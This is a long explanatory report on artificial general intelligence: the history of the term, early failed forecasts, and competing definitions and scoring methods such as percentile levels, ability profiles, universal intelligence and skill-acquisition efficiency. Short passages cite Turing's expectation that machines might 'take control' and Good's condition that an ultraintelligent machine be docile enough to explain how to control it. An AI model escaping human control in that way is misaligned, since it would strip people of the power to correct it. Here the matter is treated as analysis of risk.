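# Artificial general intelligence as Holy Grail or Pandora's box: what it means, whether it can be built, and whether it should be

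## Where the idea of artificial general intelligence comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence with roughly the breadth and competence of a human being. People dispute the exact threshold, so a claim about AGI means little unless the speaker's definition is known. Researchers set out to build such a machine in the 1950s. Most of them stopped talking about it as a near prospect in the 1970s, and a small group revived the aim under its current name around 2002. Several large companies now say it is their goal. Some people expect AGI to be the most useful invention ever made, some expect a catastrophe, and others think the idea is too muddled to support either expectation.

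### Basic vocabulary

A *narrow AI* performs well only on the kind of task its makers built it for. A spam filter, for example, can sort millions of messages but cannot book a train. AGI would be more like a capable new colleague, who can draft a contract and then learn an unfamiliar accounting program without being taught. *Superintelligence* is machine intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A chess program on a phone is already that much better than the world champion, but only at chess.

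How many kinds of task a system can do, usually called its *generality*, is separate from how well it does each, called its *performance*. Much confusion comes from treating the two as one. The journalist George Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general though barely articulate.

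A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, now usually a large language model that can also use tools and act. The top paid tier of a chatbot probably runs on one. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. This report will often mention the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes it as a test that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal.

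*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. For example, an assistant program told to clear a crowded inbox might delete every message. The program was competent enough and followed the instruction literally, but the user wanted something else.

### The first ambition and the first forecasts

The founders of the field did not need the word "general", because they already took artificial intelligence to mean general intelligence. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 working on the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". McCarthy and colleagues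 wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. They suspected that the computers of the day might be too small and slow, but thought the greater obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

Forecasts soon followed. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list and notes that the chess prediction came true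 only after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction was clearly fulfilled even later. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call such models AGI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one of them open since 1999, and released proofs that a computer can check step by step.

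Simon never withdrew his predictions. When a philosopher asked him for the source of the one about chess, he replied that the four together were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His view is understandable, at least for chess and theorems, but anyone who had planned around the dates would have been badly misled.

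The best-known forecasts of that era are also weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, went back to the original sources. Most histories quote Simon's claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960 and doubts that it meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article's plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", make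 his denial believable.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Not all researchers shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

On Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, the optimists were so far off partly because some of them thought chess contained the core of human thought, so a program that mastered it would be most of the way to mastering everything else. But the methods that worked for chess were useful for very little else. By the early to mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the general problem was, and the profitable work of the following decade was narrow. R1, a program that configured orders for the computer maker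 Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

This record gives good reason to distrust confident predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, even from the people who know the field best, but much weaker reason to think it impossible. Conversable Economist likewise notes that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove that later optimism is unfounded.

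### A name that two people coined

By the 1990s "artificial intelligence" mostly meant narrow programs, and the old aim of building real thinking machines had become slightly disreputable. Anyone who talked about it looked like "a nutcase", the researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser. The aim needed a new name, and the term "artificial general intelligence" was coined for it twice.

The first use of the term came from outside that circle. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) warned mainly about factories that could copy themselves molecule by molecule, and what they would do to the military balance between states. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought AI could produce the same dangers without such factories. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge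 and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

Gubrud's argument depends on the last condition. Gubrud argues that people limit the pace of arms production. They get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse to be herded into senseless wars. A state that replaces them has a war machine it can order into action "without delay or resistance", so its rivals have a strong reason to build one first.

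Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI. The working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that he did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied that everything else was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase in discussing a different question, whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel's group learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

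Goertzel acknowledged two faults in the new name. No real intelligence is totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Both faults remain, and they explain much of the later disagreement over definitions.

Companies then adopted the term. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded the London laboratory DeepMind with Legg and others, told a conference near San Francisco that he would talk about ways to build AGI, according to an article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' site. OpenAI later wrote AGI into its charter, and for some years its agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been achieved, as Huxiu recounts. By September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that he personally thought AGI had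 arrived.

The meaning of "AGI" changed as the term spread. Goertzel's circle treated human-level intelligence as an arbitrary point on a longer scale. Many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or consciousness, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser.

### The Grail and Pandora's jar

Two old stories are the usual shorthand for what people hope and fear from AGI. The Holy Grail comes from medieval romance, where King Arthur's knights leave everything else to look for it. Comparing AGI to the Grail implies that the prize justifies the sacrifices and casualties of the quest. Pandora comes from the Greek poet Hesiod. She opens a storage jar, which a later mistranslation turned into a box, and sickness and trouble escape into the world. She gets the lid back on with only hope still inside, but nothing that has escaped returns. The story is relevant to AGI because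 some acts cannot be undone by stopping.

The pairing of "Holy Grail" and "Pandora's box" is a common label for AGI, with no particular author. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), the announcement of a radio interview, uses only the first phrase. It calls AGI the "holy grail" of people who work on machine learning and, in the same sentence, the thing they fear most.

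The British mathematician I. J. Good had expressed both the hope and the fear six decades earlier. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the *last* invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*,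 quotes the passage in full and reads the opening line as a worry that people would otherwise destroy themselves.

The first half of that sentence describes the Grail, and the condition in the second half introduces the danger of Pandora's box. The condition has to hold for the first machine, because people may no longer have the power to correct a mistake after an intelligence explosion. It is also a strange condition, since the machine itself is supposed to supply the method of control. People would therefore have to depend on its docility before they had any way to ensure it.

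Good's predicted dates were wrong, as Simon's were. According to Muehlhauser, in 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument does not depend on any date. Alan Turing saw the danger before Good did, remarking in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments about the risks of AI.

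For decades such remarks stayed among specialists and readers of science fiction. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide public in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that all three could lead to things that copy themselves, and that they rest on knowledge anyone can pass on, whereas a nuclear bomb needs rare materials. He called them new Pandora's boxes, already almost open, and proposed that people give up some lines of research. Joy's career in computing made his argument hard to dismiss as hostility to technology.

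### Three questions inside the two images

These images build too many assumptions into the debate. A knight who seeks the Grail assumes that there is one such object, that a worthy seeker can reach it, and that it is good. Pandora already has the jar, and the listener already knows that its contents are bad. With either image, AGI appears to be a definite thing within reach, and the only question left is whether to want it. Neither image fits the view that "general intelligence" names no single thing, or the view that nobody will build it this century.

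The topic is best treated as three questions: what AGI is, whether people can build it, and whether they should. The second and third depend on how the first is answered. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. By their definition, AGI has already been built, and the third question is about products already in use. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. By that standard, the second and third questions are both still open.

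Once a definition is fixed, however, whether AGI can be built and whether it should be are separate questions. Gubrud thought AGI feasible within decades and dreaded the arms race it might start, while Good also thought it feasible but believed that human survival depended on it. A person may also think AGI impossible and wish it were not, or think it possible and desirable but object to how companies are pursuing it.

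## Definitions by what a machine can do

Most people who define AGI choose a set of things that people can do, a group of people to compare the machine with, and a level of performance it has to reach. Applying such a definition doesn't require knowing how the machine works inside or whether it understands anything. The best-known definitions of this kind use paid work, percentile ranks across many tasks, or scores on tests of mental ability. The same machine can count as AGI under one definition but not another, often because of details that people leave out when they quote the definitions, such as whom the machine has to beat.

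### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter that April, when it was new. The definition is a natural one for a company, because people already measure work in hours and wages, and much of what they hope for or fear from AGI, such as cheap medicine or mass unemployment, would come about through work.

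The definition is less clear about which work counts. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, seems to be left out. The value of work also changes once machines take it over, because people pay little for what a machine does almost free, and workers move into other jobs. In 1800 most people worked the land. Machines have since taken over most of that labour in rich countries without being generally intelligent. The words "highly autonomous" probably exclude machines like the combine harvester, but the list of jobs still has to be fixed at some date, and the charter gives none. A machine that outperformed people at most of the work of 2018 might not outperform them at most of the work they still did afterwards.

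The definition also leaves unclear whether physical labour counts. If it includes nursing, building and cleaning, AGI needs capable robots. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, notes that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021 and infers that OpenAI did not mean to include such work. In that case the definition covers roughly what a person can do at a desk, which is much less than its wording suggests. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. A system could be smarter than people in conversation and still be unable to hold down a job.

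The hardest case for the economic definition is a machine that could do a job but doesn't. Suppose a system keeps accounts better than nearly all accountants, but the law requires a human signature and clients prefer a person. The word "outperform" suggests that ability is enough. Morris and colleagues think ability should be enough, since legal and social obstacles don't change how capable a system is. However, economists can most easily collect evidence about what firms actually buy.

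Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, and applied each kind to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones could not judge the claim by the economic definitions, because it came with no evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more a demonstration than a finding, but this conclusion seems right. Trials in which machines do whole jobs could settle whether they outperform people at those jobs, but exam results cannot.

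The charter also leaves "humans" undefined. Morris and colleagues match its definition to a level at which a system outperforms 99% of skilled adults. That is a demanding reading, because an employer might replace a typical worker with a system that is only slightly better.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) prefer to leave economics out of the concept. They point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so money is a poor sign of generality. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

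### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the charter's, and decided a single threshold was a mistake. They proposed a scale instead, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system's performance on six levels and its generality as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
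|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by an AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
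| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (such a system would be a superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so the models' overall rating was "Emerging AGI". Physical tasks do not count towards the rating, but a general system must be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues also want tests of whether it asks for help when it needs to.

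The scale makes some disputes about AGI look smaller. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who hold that language models were already AGI in 2023, are talking about Level 1, while OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues read it, is about Level 4. The two sides could agree on every fact about a model and disagree only about which level to call AGI.

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for a single task but awkward for a long list. If the list contains many specialist tasks, a good electrician who speaks one language and has never studied law or chemistry is below the median of skilled adults on nearly all of them. So is everybody else, which means no human being would be a Competent general intelligence. If the list contains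 only things that almost every adult does, such as reading a letter or planning a trip, many people would pass, and so might a fairly modest machine. The choice of tasks therefore matters at least as much as the percentile.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

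Even experts mix up comparison groups. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although by their own rule it should be compared with people who can draw. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI, which is measured against the median skilled person. The median human cannot read French at all, so matching that level is much easier than matching the median skilled reader of French.

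Another complaint is that a system that had mastered half of all cognitive tasks would fit neither the "narrow" column nor the "general" one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore grades generality as well, by the range of tasks an agent has mastered. One of its upper grades is for agents that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify such systems, presents both schemes. Grading generality is a simple fix, but it also requires an agreed list of tasks.

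### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list of abilities from more than a century of work by psychologists on what a test of general ability should include. The comparison is with abilities that educated people commonly have, not with the combined knowledge of all specialists.

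The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy according to which test scores tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided each into narrower tasks. The result is a specification more than a fixed exam, so anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the answers. A score of 100% means AGI. These are the scores they gave two OpenAI models:

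| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

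Of the 30 points that separate GPT-4 and GPT-5, 13 come from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. Storage of long-term memories did not improve. A typical test of this is to show the system a draft novel and ask the next day how it ended. Both models lost marks on retrieval because they often made things up. GPT-5 got a low mark for speed because it was quick only at reading, writing and arithmetic, and slow with images and sound.

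Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a strong ability can hide a missing one. A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time it starts a task, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and caution against mistaking them for the missing abilities.

This differs slightly from the view of Morris and colleagues, for whom only results matter. If a workaround gives the same results as memory, it is hard to say what the machine lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the results differ, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Since this is a claim about performance, sufficiently long tasks could test it.

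### What to do with a zero

With equal weights, the total is the average of the ten ability scores, so strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

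A geometric mean is much stricter. It multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root. With GPT-5's marks as percentages of the maximum for each ability, the product is

90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30 = 0,

and the tenth root of zero is zero. GPT-4 also gets zero. By this method the two models are equal, even though GPT-5 is better at seven of the ten abilities and worse at none.

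Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between the two. The tool is the generalised mean, which raises each score s to a power p, averages the results, and then undoes the power:

A(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the more an uneven profile lowers the score. At p = 0.5, for example, the square roots of GPT-5's marks average about 7.0, and squaring that gives 49%, compared with 57% for the ordinary average.

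Fourati does not pick a single exponent. The measure is the average of A(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1. Much lower exponents would track only the weakest ability and would miss progress anywhere else, whereas an exponent of 1 hides complete failures. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table.)

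The idea is reasonable, but the numbers depend heavily on largely arbitrary choices. Half of the range of exponents lies below zero, where GPT-5 scores almost zero because of one missing ability. Averaging from 0 to 1 would nearly double its score. The formula also fails when a score is zero and the exponent is zero or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. As a result, the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is zero. A floor of one thousandth would have made it about 31%, and no memory test is precise enough to tell a thousandth from a millionth.

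Small improvements from zero also raise the geometric mean sharply. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Using the scores in the table, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from zero to 54%. A jump that large may be justified if memory really is the bottleneck.

A deaf graduate would score zero for auditory processing. Even with full marks for everything else, the graduate would get a little under 40% under Fourati's strict averaging, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. A zero should lower the total that much only if a general mind cannot do without the missing ability. Long-term memory is a better candidate than hearing, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose their ten abilities on that basis.

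Fourati also compares the measure with outside tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match.

### A profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem by not adding anything up. Three of its authors, including Shane Legg, also co-wrote the levels paper. The newer paper lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which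 combine the basic faculties, bring the list to ten.

They propose to test a system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and report the percentage of them the system outperforms. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This solves the electrician's problem because the people sampled need no special skill. It also sets a lower standard for specialist knowledge than the 2023 comparison with skilled adults.

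According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably fail at some things most people can do. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not say that any of these profiles is AGI.

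The framework came without results because many of the tests it needed did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that did exist were public, so models might have seen the answers in training. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new tests.

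Tools make the comparison harder. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system searches the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test mostly measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. The score also depends on the harness, the software that surrounds the model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for the harness's contribution to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the human sample get the same tools.

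### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

If all abilities rose and fell together, the method of averaging would hardly matter. In people, they do to some extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, behind the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, though most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks.

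Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. The figure for models is so high partly because newer models are better at everything, but it was still 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

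The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. On four of the benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that. Krakauer links the decline to models trained to reason at length, which outperformed other models by more on some tests than on others. But the last group contains four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Scores on some tests were also nearing their maximum by then, which alone can weaken correlations. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the old ones in, the common factor never explained less than 90% of the variation on those four benchmarks.

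Better evidence of specialisation comes from the differences that remained after Krakauer subtracted the common factor. Models that did unusually well at competition mathematics also tended to do well at graduate science, and models that did unusually well at school arithmetic tended to do well at coding. After the subtraction, scores in one pair of subjects were mostly negatively correlated with scores in the other.

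Krakauer concludes that AI is heading towards a more varied collection of abilities rather than towards AGI. This follows only if "general intelligence" means a strong correlation between scores. Morris and Hendrycks and their colleagues use it to mean a high enough level of ability across a wide enough range. Scores can correlate strongly even when every model lacks an ability. If every model scored zero on long-term memory, that test would not vary between models, and the common factor could be as strong as ever. None of the five main benchmarks tests long-term memory, sight or hearing, so a strong common factor is no reason to ignore the zero in GPT-5's row.

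### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Two other terms are often used in place of AGI but mean something different. One is "powerful AI", which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers because he finds "AGI" imprecise. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer like a remote worker and carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Amodei also assumes millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

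Powerful AI is measured against the very best specialists, so it would come near the top of Morris and colleagues' scale and far above a well-educated adult. The description also includes the number of copies. The other definitions judge one system at a time, so a single slow and expensive machine could qualify as AGI under them without being a country of geniuses.

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Morris and colleagues quote Anthropic's stated aim to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society".

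AI could transform the world without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Recursive AI" that does all the work of AI research without human help, and a "Pandemic AI" that can design and produce new pathogens. They think some such systems could arrive before AGI. A machine could also match a well-educated adult in every respect and change little, if it cost more to run than a person's salary or if governments kept it out of use. "Transformative AI" is therefore a more useful idea than AGI for somebody who mainly cares about consequences. But it is a poor trigger for a law or a contract, because people may not be able to confirm a transformation until it is well under way.

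## Definitions by how well a machine learns

Definitions based on paid work, percentiles or mental tests depend mostly on what a machine can already do. A rival tradition defines general intelligence by how well a machine learns new skills. On this view, no list of mastered tasks can establish general intelligence, because a machine can have a skill without having learned it. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn bookkeeping or Portuguese too. A chess program may play well because engineers wrote the skill into it, and its victories are then evidence of the engineers' intelligence. Aguilera Briones treats performance and skill acquisition as two different quantities rather than two estimates of the same one. If that is right, more test results will not resolve the disagreement.

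### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt at a formal definition came from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reduces dozens of published definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expresses this mathematically.

An *agent* is anything that observes and acts, such as a program, a dog or a person at a keyboard. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

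The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent and μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
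- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever it switches buttons. The third is chess. The numbers are invented, and a real description of chess would need far more than ten bits.

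| Environment | K | Weight | V for a chess program | V for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Υ | | | about 0.001 | about 0.325 |

The chess program plays perfectly but scores almost nothing, which is also Legg and Hutter's verdict on Deep Blue. The learner falls a little short of full marks on the button games because it has to try the wrong button before it finds the right one. A slower learner would lose more reward, and would do so in nearly every environment, so the formula penalizes slow learning even without a separate term for it.

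There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. There is also a practical reason to doubt the weighting. A kitchen or a law firm would take an enormous program to describe, so its weight is practically zero, and an agent could do badly in every environment that people care about and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter expect that a very high scorer would also cope with many complex environments,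 which is plausible, but the formula does not guarantee it for any particular one.

A more famous difficulty is that nobody can compute K. To find the shortest program for something, one would have to run every shorter candidate and see whether any gives the same output. Some candidates never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Finding a 500-bit program therefore shows that the complexity is at most 500 bits, but no general method can show that it isn't lower.

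As a result, nobody can calculate Υ for a dog or a language model. The definition also sets no threshold for AGI, because nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether the human score might be unimpressive compared with those of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

One can approximate K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. An earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo did this with letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j". Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the full definition into a working test. But the choice of programming language still matters. If a language had chess built in, chess might take one bit to describe and the button games three and four. The chess program would then score 0.5 and the learner about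 0.21, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter admit that such reversals can happen, but expect them to matter little for highly capable agents if the language is simple.

They also argue that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If randomness meant passing a fixed set of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument for having an ideal in mind and against treating any fixed list of tasks as the meaning of intelligence, but it does not help anyone who has to decide whether a particular machine qualifies.

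### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it scores, regardless of how it got its abilities. They accept that even a machine with an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it scored well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that this misses what intelligence is. He says developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice, without making a system any better at handling something new.

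Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Simplified, each task contributes

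value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. *Value* is how much the person measuring cares about the task. *Generalisation difficulty*, between 0 and 1, is how much of a good solution the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training examples. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

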